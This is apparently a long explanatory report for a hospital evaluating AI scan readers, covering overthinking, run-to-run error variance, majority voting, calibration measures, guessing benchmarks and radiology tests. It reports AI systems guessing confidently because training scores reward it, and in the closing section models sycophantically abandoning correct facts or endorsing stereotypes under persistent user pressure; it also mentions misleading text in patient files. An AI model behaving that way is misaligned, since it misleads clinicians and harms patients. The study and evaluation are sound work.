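Researchers made three small open models reason longer by adding "Wait" whenever a model tried to stop. On school mathematics, the smallest model's accuracy rose from 82.2% to 87.3% as its reasoning grew from 385 to 1,100 tokens, then fell to 70.3% at about 16,000. They also sampled several answers at each length and measured their entropy, which is zero if every answer is the same and rises as the answers vary more. Entropy rose from 0.23 at 385 tokens to 2.79 at about 6,100. On a harder set of problems, it rose from 0.02 to 0.12 while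 accuracy improved by 1.5 points, then to 3.0 as accuracy fell below its starting level.

These results show that variation and errors grew together, but not that the variation caused the errors. As with the flip counts, adding "Wait" may have caused some of the errors, and the largest model had only 8 billion parameters. The picture of a line suits a numerical estimate better than a choice between "collapse" and "no collapse", where an answer is either right or wrong.

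The claim that early gains from longer reasoning are an illusion is too general, but a hospital can check whether it holds for its own model by running the model many times at lower and higher effort. If the most common answer improves at higher effort, the model is reasoning better, because extra randomness spreads answers out without moving their centre and so cannot turn the most common answer from wrong to right. The gain may be luck if only occasional runs improve.

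### Losing track of an exact state

Some tasks require a model to keep track of exact information through a long series of changes. A utility's operators may need to know which circuit breakers are open after 25 switching operations, and one mistake makes the rest of the record wrong. *The Deterministic Horizon* tested twelve models, including GPT-4o, o3 and Claude Opus 4.5, on puzzles that require the same kind of tracking. The model had to turn one ordering of up to 16 items into another by swapping adjacent items, and it got credit only if its swaps produced the exact target order.

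In the simple formula from Wu and colleagues, a step is equally risky wherever it comes in the chain. *The Deterministic Horizon* proposes that the risk grows as the chain gets longer:

ε(d) = ε₀ + γ × d/L

Here ε(d) is the chance of a mistake at step d, ε₀ is the basic risk, γ sets how fast the risk grows, and L is the number of steps over which the model can still use its own earlier text reliably. The proposed reason is attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier text, which spreads more thinly as that text grows. Adding up the risks gives an upper limit on the chance that the first m steps contain no mistake:

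exp(−m × ε₀ − γ × m(m + 1) / (2L))

For GPT-4o, the fitted values give a basic risk of 2% plus 0.1 percentage points for every step so far. The limit on accuracy is then about 77% after 10 steps, 50% after 22 and 34% after 30. Measured accuracy was 78% on puzzles that needed 10 swaps and 34% on those that needed 30. The match is close partly because the researchers fitted the values to these same results. With a constant 2% risk, the limit after 30 steps would be about 55%.

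The "horizon" of the title is the number of steps at which accuracy falls to 50%, and it was between 19 and 31 for all twelve models. An accuracy of 50% is far too low for safety-critical work. At 95%, the formula gives GPT-4o a horizon of 2.4 steps.

Unlike this account, that of Wu and colleagues implies that a model should improve a good deal when it learns the right number of steps. Telling the models how many swaps the shortest solution needed raised accuracy by 5.7 points on average. Training one small model on 5,000 solutions of the best length added only 0.9 points, and prompts that encouraged longer reasoning added about one point. When the models could call an exact search program, they solved 76% to 94% of the longer puzzles, compared with 17% to 42% without it.

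The training result is less decisive than it looks. The researchers chose the 5-point threshold for testing the rival account themselves, and Wu and colleagues never predicted a gain of that size. Telling the models the right length passed that threshold. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, training on solutions of the best length helped enough for a six-layer model to beat a nine-layer one. The two mechanisms can also operate together, with the difficulty of each step mattering most in short chains and lost information mattering most in long ones.

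The papers' findings about capable models are compatible, though they seem to conflict. In *The Deterministic Horizon*, models with about 70 billion parameters reached 28 steps, compared with 19 or 20 for models a tenth of that size. A stronger model can thus handle a longer chain of reasoning, even if, as Wu and colleagues found, it does best with a shorter one when either is possible.

The account covers only tasks with an exact state to maintain, so it is of little help in judging whether a scan shows a collapsed lung. The tested models are also old, and the search program never made mistakes, so tools may help less in practice than they did in the tests. One of the researchers works for two AI companies that may have a commercial interest in systems with tools, although neither company funded the study. Even so, handing exact record-keeping to an ordinary program takes few resources and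 is easy to check, so it makes sense for a utility whatever the exact horizon of its model.

A deployer can look for signs of each cause in its own test results:

| Cause | Likely signs | Likely remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes add up over the steps | Small slips anywhere in the chain, and a lower best effort level for a more capable model | Lower effort, or a more capable model |
| Answers spread out between runs | Runs on the same case agree at low effort and disagree at high effort | Several shorter runs and a vote |
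| The model loses track of an exact state | Accuracy falls with the number of changes to track, and slips become more frequent later in the chain | A program that tracks the state |

Nobody has tested this way of telling the causes apart, and different causes can produce the same sign. For example, random slips at separate steps also make runs disagree. Many providers hide the full chain of thought, so the deployer may have to vary the number of changes in its test cases instead of looking for the first slip.

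### How much of the error varies between runs

A model can fail by giving the same wrong answer every time or by giving different answers on different runs. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how much of the error was of each kind. They were following up a 2023 survey by Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, one of the paper's authors. One group of people had ranked AI models, humans, other living things and organisations by intelligence, and another group had ranked them by how coherently they behaved. The entities that ranked as more intelligent tended to rank as less coherent. The survey recorded only opinions, so the new paper replaced them with a calculation:

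error = bias² + variance

error incoherence = variance / error

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much individual answers differ from that average. Suppose a model reads one scan ten times and gets it wrong three times. If a right reading scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0, the average score is 0.7, which is 0.3 below the target of 1, so bias² is 0.09. The mean squared error is 0.3. It is the sum of bias² and variance, so the variance is 0.21. Error incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance, which here is 0.21 / 0.3, or 70%.

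If the model also gets a second scan wrong all ten times, its error on that scan is 1, all of it bias. Across both scans, variance totals 0.21 and error totals 1.3, so error incoherence falls to 16% even though the model is performing much worse.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the open Qwen3 models, with at least 30 runs per question in most experiments. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, every model's errors were more incoherent on questions with longer average reasoning. For multiple-choice questions, they calculated incoherence from probabilities, and other versions of the calculation gave similar results.

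The same pattern appeared on SWE-Bench, a benchmark in which models fix faults in real software. Each of its 500 tasks comes with tests that the repaired program should pass, so the researchers could compare which tests passed on each run. The more actions a model took, the more its failures varied. The trend was steepest for o3-mini, which started with the most consistent errors.

They also trained small models to imitate an optimizer, a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a curved surface. Error incoherence rose with every step. Larger models finished closer to the lowest point, but increasing their size reduced bias much faster than variance, meaning they learned the goal sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

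### Model size and spontaneous long reasoning

Larger language models are not always less consistent, although the optimizer result might suggest they are. On general knowledge questions, larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors at every level of difficulty. Their remaining errors were more consistent than those of smaller models on easy questions, but on the hardest questions they were as incoherent or slightly more so, though this trend was noisy. A hospital therefore cannot assume that a larger model's remaining mistakes will repeat in a test, which would make them easier to find.

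Reasoning length had a clearer effect when the model chose it than when the effort setting was raised. For each GPQA question, Hägele and colleagues split the runs into those with more reasoning than the median for that question and those with less. Errors were much more incoherent in the longer half, though accuracy was about the same in both. Raising the effort setting improved accuracy and made errors slightly more consistent for every model except Sonnet 4.

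An unusually long run on an ordinary scan may therefore be a sign that another run would give a different answer, even if the hospital has chosen a good effort level. It is weaker evidence that the answer is wrong. *Don't Overthink it* found that longer reasoning on the same question was less accurate, but Hägele and colleagues found almost no difference in accuracy.

### Objections to the "hot mess" reading

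Critics of the paper objected first to its use of the word "incoherence". The word usually describes an agent that contradicts itself or works against its own aims. By the paper's measure, a model that always gives the same wrong answer has an error incoherence of zero, while one that makes a single random mistake in 1,000 runs scores close to 100%. A high score therefore does not mean that a model reasons badly or fails often. Critics also said the paper overstated the effect of model size, since larger models were equally or more consistent in many of its experiments.

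Another objection is that some questions may have one answer that is easy to justify briefly and several others that look plausible only after a long argument. Long runs on such a question would then give more varied answers than short runs, whatever the model. Results from the higher effort setting support this objection, because it lengthened the reasoning without making errors less consistent in most models. It is therefore unclear whether spontaneous long reasoning causes the variation or only accompanies it.

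The paper also concluded that future AI failures would look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. The evidence for this is thin. Small models in the optimizer experiment had a large bias because they lacked ability, not because they had learned a different goal. Critics added that harder tasks naturally produce more random mistakes, so it is unsurprising that variance makes up a larger share of the error on them. Hägele and colleagues chose tasks with well-defined right answers and say their method is difficult to apply to hidden or open-ended goals.

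After the criticism, Hägele and colleagues revised their summary to describe the relationship between intelligence and error incoherence as "inconsistent" and to call the growth of variance on long tasks their most robust finding. That finding still holds as a correlation. Although its cause is unsettled, it is useful to a hospital because it means that a single run is a poor test of a long task.

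### Taking a vote over several runs

Averaging a model's answers reduces the part of its error that varies from run to run. Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. Variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, while bias stayed the same. In the example of the scan that the model misread three times out of ten, averaging seven runs would cut the variance from 0.21 to 0.03 but leave bias² at 0.09.

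A hospital that runs a model several times on the same scan needs one diagnosis, so it would take a majority vote. If the model reads a scan correctly 70% of the time, the majority of five independent runs is right about 84% of the time. If it reads a harder scan correctly only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 32% of the time, which is worse than a single run. Voting reinforces the answer the model gives most often, so it would not correct errors on the easy questions that leading models repeatedly get wrong.

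Splitting tokens among several short chains of reasoning can work better than spending them on one long chain. With a budget of 16,000 tokens per question, Ghosal and colleagues' smallest model lost 11.8 points on school mathematics when it used one extended chain, and gained 10.1 points when it used separate chains and took a vote. Wu and colleagues grouped answers by reasoning length and counted votes only from the three groups whose answers agreed most. On 100 GPQA questions, this beat an ordinary vote for two small models. The hospital should still compare a vote with the best single effort level, because one badly overlong chain is a weak baseline.

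More runs also use more computation. The number of runs that gives a system its best overall accuracy can be more than individual cases need, a kind of waste that *On the Overscaling Curse of Parallel Thinking* (2026) distinguishes from overthinking. Five runs on every scan would mostly confirm answers that were never in doubt. A hospital could start with two runs and add more only when they disagree, although both runs can make the same mistake.

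Voting works for scans because nothing happens to the patient until the runs are finished. An agent that has already given a drug or opened a circuit breaker cannot go back and try again, and Hägele and colleagues note that averaging is impractical for such actions. If there is time, the operator can still have several runs propose the next action and compare the proposals before any is carried out.

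## Testing whether the system knows when it may be wrong

Sending a radiologist the scans the system is least confident about lowers the error rate only if the system is less confident on the scans it gets wrong. Accuracy tests do not measure this, and some very accurate models do badly at it.

### Two measures on ten scans

A system is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches the share of its answers that prove right. Of 50 readings marked 80%, about 40 should be correct. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE), which sorts answers into bins by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

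ECE = Σ (n_m / n) × |acc_m − conf_m|

Here n is the number of answers, n_m is the number in bin m, acc_m is the share of those that are right, and conf_m is their average stated confidence. The Brier score needs no bins:

Brier score = (1/n) × Σ (c_i − y_i)²

The stated confidence for answer i is c_i, and y_i is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better on both measures.

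The table shows two invented systems that give the same ten readings, seven of them right. System C's confidence varies, while system D's is always 70%.

| Scan | Reading | Confidence, C | Squared error, C | Confidence, D | Squared error, D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Right | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.7 | 0.09 |
| 2 | Right | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.7 | 0.09 |
| 3 | Right | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.7 | 0.09 |
| 4 | Right | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.7 | 0.09 |
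| 5 | Right | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.7 | 0.09 |
| 6 | Right | 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.7 | 0.09 |
| 7 | Wrong | 0.7 | 0.49 | 0.7 | 0.49 |
| 8 | Wrong | 0.7 | 0.49 | 0.7 | 0.49 |
| 9 | Right | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.7 | 0.09 |
| 10 | Wrong | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.7 | 0.49 |

Half of C's answers are in the 90% bin, and all five are right. The gap there is 0.10, which adds 0.05 to the ECE. In the 70% bin only one answer in three is right, and the gap of 0.37 adds 0.11. The 50% bin has no gap, so the ECE is 0.16. C's squared errors add up to 1.62, so its Brier score is 0.162. D states 70% confidence for every answer and is right 70% of the time, so its ECE is zero. Its Brier score is 0.21, slightly worse than C's.

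D's confidence is useless for deferral, because the hospital would have to accept all ten readings or none. With C, it could accept the five readings marked 90% and send the other five, which include all three errors, to a radiologist. A third measure, AUROC, captures this difference as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. C scores 0.83 and D scores 0.5, the same as a coin toss.

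For a deployer that plans to defer uncertain cases, a system's ability to rank its answers by how likely they are to be right matters more than its expected calibration error (ECE). A hospital can correct a calibration error once it has measured it. For example, if answers marked 90% prove right 99% of the time, staff can treat 90% as 99%. But if the system gives every answer the same confidence, no correction to the scores will show staff which cases to defer.

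A low ECE can also hide a fault where it does the most harm. Suppose a system reads 1,000 scans, gives 99% confidence on 100 of them, and gets only 90 of those right. That bin adds just 0.009 to the ECE, so the score could still look excellent, even though the hospital's weighting treats these overconfident answers as five times as bad as a deferral. With ten bins of equal width, the top bin would also include answers given 91% confidence, making the fault even harder to see.

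### When lower confidence looks like better calibration

OpenAI's o3 seemed a large step forward when it came out in April 2025. Han, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?*, tested it at Scale AI on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult expert questions. They used a version of calibration error that squares the gaps between confidence and accuracy before averaging them. They also calculated the error each model would have had if its confidence had been a random number between 0 and 100.

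| Model | Accuracy | Average confidence | Calibration error | Error with random confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 8.0% | 93% | 83% | 45% |
| o3-mini | 13.4% | 96% | 80% | 42% |
| o4-mini | 18.1% | 77% | 57% | 39% |
| o3 | 20.3% | 55% | 34% | 36% |

o3's error was less than half of o1's, but it was not significantly better than random numbers. Its confidence was spread almost evenly from 0 to 100, and answers with high confidence were not clearly more accurate than answers with low confidence. The score improved mainly because the average came down. A model with o3's accuracy that stated 20% on every question would have had a calibration error close to zero and told its users nothing.

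Han and colleagues then gave the models simple school mathematics problems. o3 got 96.7% right with an average confidence of 84%, for a calibration error of 24%, while o4-mini stated 99% confidence and had an error of 3%. When the researchers also asked the models to explain their confidence scores, o3's error fell to 9%, even though it gave no explanation. Because a small change in wording can change the result this much, the hospital should test with the exact prompt it will use. It should also compare the system with two baselines, one that assigns confidence at random and one that assigns the same confidence to every scan.

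### Four studies of reasoning and confidence

Researchers disagree about whether longer reasoning makes a model's confidence more accurate. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) found that it does, and *Beware of Reasoning Overconfidence* (Guan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that long chains of thought reduce overconfidence. *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth, 2025) found the opposite. The abstract of *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (Mei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also reports the opposite. The four studies varied different things and compared confidence with different standards.

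| Study | What varied | Task | Standard for confidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yoon and colleagues | Reasoning training or, for one model, reasoning on or off | General knowledge and exam questions | Whether the answer was right | Reasoning models better calibrated in 33 of 36 comparisons |
| Guan and colleagues | Short and long chains, mostly from different models | Timetables and number puzzles with many solutions | Share of all solutions found | Long chains less overconfident |
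| Lacombe and colleagues | Reasoning budget of one model | Climate and cancer-hazard statements | Experts' own confidence labels | Larger budgets more overconfident |
| Mei and colleagues | Effort level of two models | Five sets of questions | Whether the answer was right | Better on average, worse on one hard set of factual questions |

Yoon and colleagues compared six reasoning models with non-reasoning counterparts from the same families, all with about 32 billion parameters. Most of the counterparts were separate models without reasoning training, but the counterpart for Qwen3 was the same model with reasoning turned off. Each model answered a question, assessed its confidence and chose one of ten confidence bands. On a general knowledge test, Qwen2.5 without reasoning training chose one of the two highest bands for more than 80% of the questions. A reasoning model built from it was almost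 exactly as accurate, but its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.04 instead of 0.13.

The researchers also cut the chains of thought at regular points and asked for an answer and a confidence level at each. The reasoning models' calibration improved steadily as the chain went on, but the other models showed no consistent trend. When the researchers deleted the passages in which one model had explored alternatives or backtracked, its expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.04 to 0.16. Reconsidering an answer sometimes makes a model abandon a right one, but it also seems to help the model judge its own uncertainty. Adding the word "Wait" to make the models keep reasoning did not reliably improve calibration further.

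The count of 33 is less reliable because the paper's main tables give identical figures for two different models, QwQ and Qwen3 with reasoning on. If this is a copying error, the comparison has data for five reasoning models instead of six. The other pairs still show the same pattern.

Guan and colleagues asked models to list every valid course timetable, or every set of numbers with a given sum, and then state their confidence in the list. With short chains of reasoning, the calibration error was above 78% for all three model families, because the models found few solutions but were still very confident. Long chains reduced the error to single digits for OpenAI's o4-mini, but it stayed above 56% for the open models. Only the Qwen comparison used the same model for short and long chains, so training may explain part of the difference in the others. In a separate experiment, extra rounds of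 reflection found more solutions and lowered confidence, which is evidence that the length of the reasoning matters. A comparable medical task would be listing every condition that could explain a shadow on a scan, rather than deciding whether a lung has collapsed.

Lacombe and colleagues took statements from reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), in which scientists label their confidence as low, medium, high or very high. They removed the labels and asked models to restore them. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash overestimated the scientists' confidence by 6% with no reasoning and by 21.3% with a reasoning budget of 384 tokens. On a similar task about causes of cancer, the overestimate rose from 15.6% to 35.6%. The model's accuracy on the climate statements started at 41.7%, peaked at 45.0% with a small budget, fell to 35.7% at 768 tokens, and returned to 41.7% at the largest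 budget.

This study is the least relevant to deferral, because it did not ask the models how confident they were in their own answers. A model can misjudge how sure climate scientists are and still correctly report low confidence in its answer. Web search raised the accuracy of the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, from 48.7% to 89.3%, and the researchers conclude that access to evidence matters more than longer reasoning. But they varied the reasoning budget of only one model. The IPCC also prints each label beside its statement in public reports, so the model may have just looked up the answers.

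Mei and colleagues ran o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet at low, medium and high effort. On graduate-level science questions, accuracy rose by 10.8% from low to high effort and calibration error fell by 5.5%. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that are hard to answer from memory, accuracy barely rose and calibration error rose much more. The models also became more confident in their wrong answers. More effort improved calibration on average across all five sets of questions, though their abstract mentions only the growth in overconfidence.

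### Whether the type of task explains the disagreement

One possible explanation is that longer reasoning makes confidence more accurate when the model has to work something out and less accurate when it has to recall a fact. If the model doesn't know the fact, extra steps may only produce arguments for a guess. Three of the studies fit this idea. Long chains of reasoning made confidence more accurate on timetables and science questions, and less accurate on SimpleQA and on labels for climate statements.

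The type of task cannot explain the whole disagreement. Yoon and colleagues found that reasoning models were better calibrated on both sets of recall questions, where the two kinds of model were about equally accurate.

A better explanation is that using a reasoning model differs from making it reason for longer. Yoon and colleagues compared reasoning models with counterparts that had no reasoning training or, for Qwen3, had reasoning turned off. The reasoning models were usually better calibrated. Mei and colleagues raised the effort level of models that were already reasoning, with mixed results. The "Wait" experiment also found no reliable gain from longer reasoning, so the two studies agree where they overlap.

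A model's accuracy also affects its ECE. If a model states about 90% confidence whatever the question, its ECE falls as its accuracy rises towards 90%, even though it is no better at recognising its mistakes. For three of the four models Mei and colleagues tested, ECE fell almost exactly in proportion as accuracy rose across the sets of questions. But accuracy is not the only cause. On one set of recall questions, the reasoning model GLM-Z1 had a lower ECE than a related model without reasoning training, although it got 57% right and the related model got 64%.

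No study has varied training, effort and type of task together, so this explanation is still tentative. A hospital should measure the system's confidence at every effort level it is considering, and give more weight to AUROC than to ECE, because a gain in accuracy alone can improve ECE. It should also include some scans too poor to read, because *Free Energy Heuristics* found that longer reasoning made models less likely to recognise that a question lacked the information needed to answer it.

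### Overconfidence on hard cases

People tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, a pattern psychologists call the hard-easy effect. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, found the same pattern in AI models. They preregistered the study, committing to a set of analyses before running it. The 11 models they tested were 88% confident on average and right on 79% of questions. The models were overconfident on logic puzzles from a law school admission test, where they averaged 58.6%, and mostly underconfident on easier questions about science and reading.

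The researchers decided to compare these tests by difficulty only after seeing the results, and the tests differ in other ways. They therefore built LifeEval, which varies the difficulty while keeping the question the same. A model receives a person's sex and age, predicts the age at which the person will die, and states the chance that the prediction is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. Official life tables give the real chance. The models put their chance of being within one year at 34.2% on average, while the real chance was 9.6%.

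Michael and colleagues also measured how quickly overconfidence grows as questions get harder. A slope of 0 means that it does not grow, and a slope of 1 means that the model's confidence does not change with difficulty. The slope averaged 0.73 for the six chat models and 0.17 for the five reasoning models. Claude Haiku 3, an old and small model, had a slope of 0.996 and an average confidence of about 80%. The reasoning models were only slightly more accurate than the chat models (54.2% against 52.8%), but their average ECE was much lower (0.037 against 0.150). These results agree with those of Yoon and colleagues and include commercial models that Yoon's team did not test.

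The researchers' simplest explanation is that confidence is a noisy signal. When questions get harder, confidence falls less than accuracy, which produces overconfidence. Easy questions produce underconfidence.

This is a problem for a hospital, because overconfidence will be greatest on the scans that most need a radiologist. Suppose a system gets 99% of 800 easy scans and 90% of 200 hard ones right, and always states 97% confidence. Its overall accuracy is 97.2%, so its ECE is only 0.002, but it is overconfident by seven points on the hard scans. Mei and colleagues noticed the same problem with older question sets, where the models looked well calibrated because they got nearly everything right. The hospital should therefore calculate each measure separately for the hard scans.

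A model may also fail to recognise which cases are hard. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) reports an experiment in which models took a graduate economics exam and rated the difficulty of each problem. The models could identify the very hardest problems, but otherwise their ratings barely matched how well they did. When the researchers added a misleading detail, it hurt performance most on the problems the models had rated easy. A hospital that referred to doctors only the scans its model rated difficult would miss errors of this kind.

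### Why training rewards guessing

Some of this overconfidence probably comes from the later stages of training. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compares six open models before and after developers trained them to follow instructions. The later versions were more accurate but worse calibrated.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues at OpenAI and Georgia Tech, 2025) argues that models hallucinate largely because of how developers score them. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong one or for "I don't know". A model asked for a stranger's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of a point if it guesses, and no chance if it declines. Over thousands of questions, a model that guesses when it doesn't know the answer will outscore an equally knowledgeable model that admits ignorance, so developers who train and select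 models for high scores encourage guessing.

The paper also explains why there are questions a model can only guess at. A model can't work out a person's birthday from patterns in ordinary text, so it can only know a birthday that appeared often enough in its training data. If a fifth of birthdays appear there only once, then by the paper's calculation a model that has finished only the first stage of training will be wrong on at least a fifth of them. Later training could teach the model to decline these questions, but the usual scoring does not reward it for declining.

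OpenAI illustrated the point with results from two of its own models on SimpleQA.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 thinking mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |

Ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini first, although it made nearly three times as many errors as the other model. Both models are old now, and they differ in more than their willingness to guess, so the comparison illustrates the argument but doesn't prove it.

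Kalai and colleagues propose that tests state a confidence threshold t in the instructions and deduct t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. Answering then raises a model's expected score only when its chance of being right is above t, which is the same rule the hospital uses for deferral. At a threshold of 98%, a right answer earns one point, declining earns zero, and a wrong answer loses 49. Compared with a right answer, a mistake is 50 points worse and declining is one point worse, which matches the hospital's weights of 50 and 1.

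### How often leading models guess

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* measures guessing on 3,000 questions in fields such as health, law and software engineering. The "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of all responses that were not fully correct, including partial answers and refusals:

hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partial + declined)

This measure shows how often a model gives a wrong answer when it does not have the right one, not the share of all its answers that are wrong.

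Leading models differ widely on this measure. Artificial Analysis found a rate of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, both at high effort. At maximum effort, it found 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 (*Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, October 2026) and 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra (*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, November 2026).

Developers can change the hallucination rate quickly. When the test was new in late 2025, The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that Google's Gemini 3 Pro had the highest accuracy, 53%, and a hallucination rate of 88%. OpenAI's rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra with no loss of accuracy, according to a September post by Artificial Analysis (2026). In October, the firm removed the questions that had become too easy, so the newer figures are not directly comparable with these. Still,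 the fall from 88% to 4% among Google's models in about a year is much too large for the revision alone to explain.

A low rate is not enough to recommend a model. In an earlier version of the results from Artificial Analysis, MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate, 1%. Judging by its name, it is a very small model with about a billion parameters. A model that small probably knows few of the answers, and it can reach 1% by declining to answer nearly all the other questions. The firm therefore also publishes a net score, in which a right answer adds a point, a wrong answer subtracts one and a refusal changes nothing.

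Gemini 4 Carbon has a net score of 54 and Claude Opus 5.5 has 48. Together with the hallucination rates, these scores imply that Opus 5.5 gets about 65% of the questions right and 17% wrong, while Carbon gets about 59% right and 5% wrong. If partial answers count as deferrals, Carbon is the better choice whenever an error is more than about one and a half times as bad as a deferral. At the hospital's weight of 50 for errors, Carbon's weighted total of errors and deferrals is less than a third of Opus 5.5's.

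The net score sets the threshold for answering at 50%, because a model gains on average by answering whenever it is more likely to be right than wrong. This treats an error as only twice as bad as a deferral. The firm's overall Intelligence Index emphasizes caution even less, with a weight of 10% for accuracy on this test and 5% for the hallucination rate. A hospital with a stricter limit should recalculate any published ranking with its own weights.

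AA-Omniscience tests whether models decline questions they cannot answer from memory. That skill differs from citing sources faithfully, which *HalluHard* measured, and from recognising an ambiguous image, so a model with a 4% hallucination rate could still be overconfident about scans.

### Sixteen models against radiologists

RadLE 2.0 ("Radiology's Last Exam") tests confidence in diagnoses made from medical images. The CRASH Lab at Ashoka University in India gave 200 difficult cases to 16 models and a panel of radiologists. The lab asked each model for a diagnosis and a confidence rating from 0 to 4, and allowed "I don't know" as an answer. A right answer with high confidence earned full points, a wrong answer with high confidence lost the same number, and "I don't know" scored zero.

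The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* reports that the radiologists scored 988.7 out of a possible 2,000 points and the best model scored 758. The strongest models were almost as accurate as the radiologists, so most of the gap comes from how the models handled uncertainty. They made more errors with high confidence and declined less often when they should have.

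Different models won on different measures:

| Measure | Best model |
|---|---|
| Confidence-weighted score | Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 |
| Accuracy | Google's Gemini 3 Pro |
| Knowing when to hand a case to a radiologist | Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 |

A hospital that lets the system clear some scans on its own needs the model whose confident answers are most reliable. A hospital that wants help deciding which scans a radiologist should see first might choose the model that is best at handing cases over. The most accurate model is not the best choice for either purpose. Like the net score in AA-Omniscience, the main score treats an error as only about twice as bad as a deferral, so the models' ranking could change if the hospital used its own weights.

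The open models and the models trained specially for medicine did much worse. They tried to answer almost every case and were often wrong, usually with medium or high confidence. The research team found that several models would have scored far higher if they had declined more often. On this test, the specialised medical models were incautious, which a hospital might not expect.

Accuracy on these images has improved much faster than caution. On the first version of the test in 2025, the best model initially got about 30% of the cases right. By November, *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025) reported that Gemini 3.0 Pro got 51% right, compared with 45% for trainees and 83% for fully qualified radiologists. Models newer than those in RadLE 2.0 are already on sale, so the best performers may have changed.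 The cases are deliberately hard and cover many conditions, so the scores do not predict how often a model would misread a routine chest scan.

### Choosing a deferral threshold from test results

The simplest way to get a confidence figure is to ask the model for one with each answer. The hospital can also run the model several times and use the share of runs that agree. Han and colleagues mention earlier evidence that repeated runs give better calibrated confidence on SimpleQA but take much more computation. Agreement also can't reveal an error that the model makes every time, because five identical wrong readings would give a confidence of 100%.

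Another method is to have a model review the first answer. Mei and colleagues started a new session, showed the model the earlier chain of thought and asked it to find flaws and state a new confidence level. This improved the calibration of o3-mini and DeepSeek R1 but made Claude 3.7 Sonnet's worse. Asking for a new confidence level without asking for flaws slightly raised the average ECE. The hospital should try each method on its own scans and keep the one that best separates right readings from wrong ones.

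It can then replace the stated confidence with the observed error rate. The table shows invented results for 1,000 scans with 20 errors, with a penalty of 50 for each error and 1 for each deferral.

| Stated confidence | Scans | Errors | Error rate | Cost if the system answers | Cost if it defers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99–100% | 500 | 2 | 0.4% | 100 | 500 |
| 95–98% | 250 | 3 | 1.2% | 150 | 250 |
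| 80–94% | 150 | 6 | 4.0% | 300 | 150 |
| Below 80% | 100 | 9 | 9.0% | 450 | 100 |

Answering every scan costs 1,000, as does deferring every scan. The cheapest policy is to answer the top two groups and defer the others, which costs 500. The second group's stated confidence falls short of the 98% threshold, but its readings are right 98.8% of the time, so answering is cheaper than deferring. A hospital that relied on stated confidence would defer most of those 250 scans for no benefit.

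The second group has only three errors, however, so its true error rate could plausibly be as high as 3%. The hospital needs more scans from that group before it can be sure that the rate is below 2%. It should also check that the large collapses and the poor bedside images do not account for the errors in the top group. It then has to test the chosen threshold on new scans, as with the choice of model and effort level.

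## Testing behaviour under pressure and with freedom to act

A deferral threshold that works on test scans can still fail in use. A doctor may insist on a different reading until the model agrees, or a document in the patient's file may contain text that misleads it. If the system can also act in the hospital's software, for example by closing requests, it may finish a task in a way nobody wanted. Accuracy and calibration scores don't measure these failures, so the hospital needs separate tests of the exact configuration it intends to use.

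### A user who will not give up

*SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) measured how long models hold a correct position against a mistaken user. A second language model played the user. It never gave up its false belief and had to make a new one-sentence argument each turn, for up to 25 turns (a turn is one message and its reply). It chose from 24 tactics, including plain disagreement, faulty logic and appeals to emotion. For each model, 100 conversations opened with a factual question that contained a false assumption, and 100 with a request for advice that assumed a stereotype was true.

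A judge model scored each reply from 0 (collapse) to 4 (holding firm). A reply counted as a collapse only if it stated the false belief as a general truth, without conditions. The table shows the share of conversations that had collapsed by the fifth turn and by the last turn.

| Model | False facts, turn 5 | False facts, turn 25 | Stereotypes, turn 5 | Stereotypes, turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
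| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 0% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 9% | 21% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 30% | 55% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 41% | 62% |

Every model collapsed more often as conversations got longer. GPT-5.6 Terra would have had a perfect score on stereotypes if the test had ended after five turns, but by the end it had collapsed in a fifth of those conversations. Repeated challenges often sway leading models, even though Queen and Zou's results suggest that a single challenge may no longer do so.

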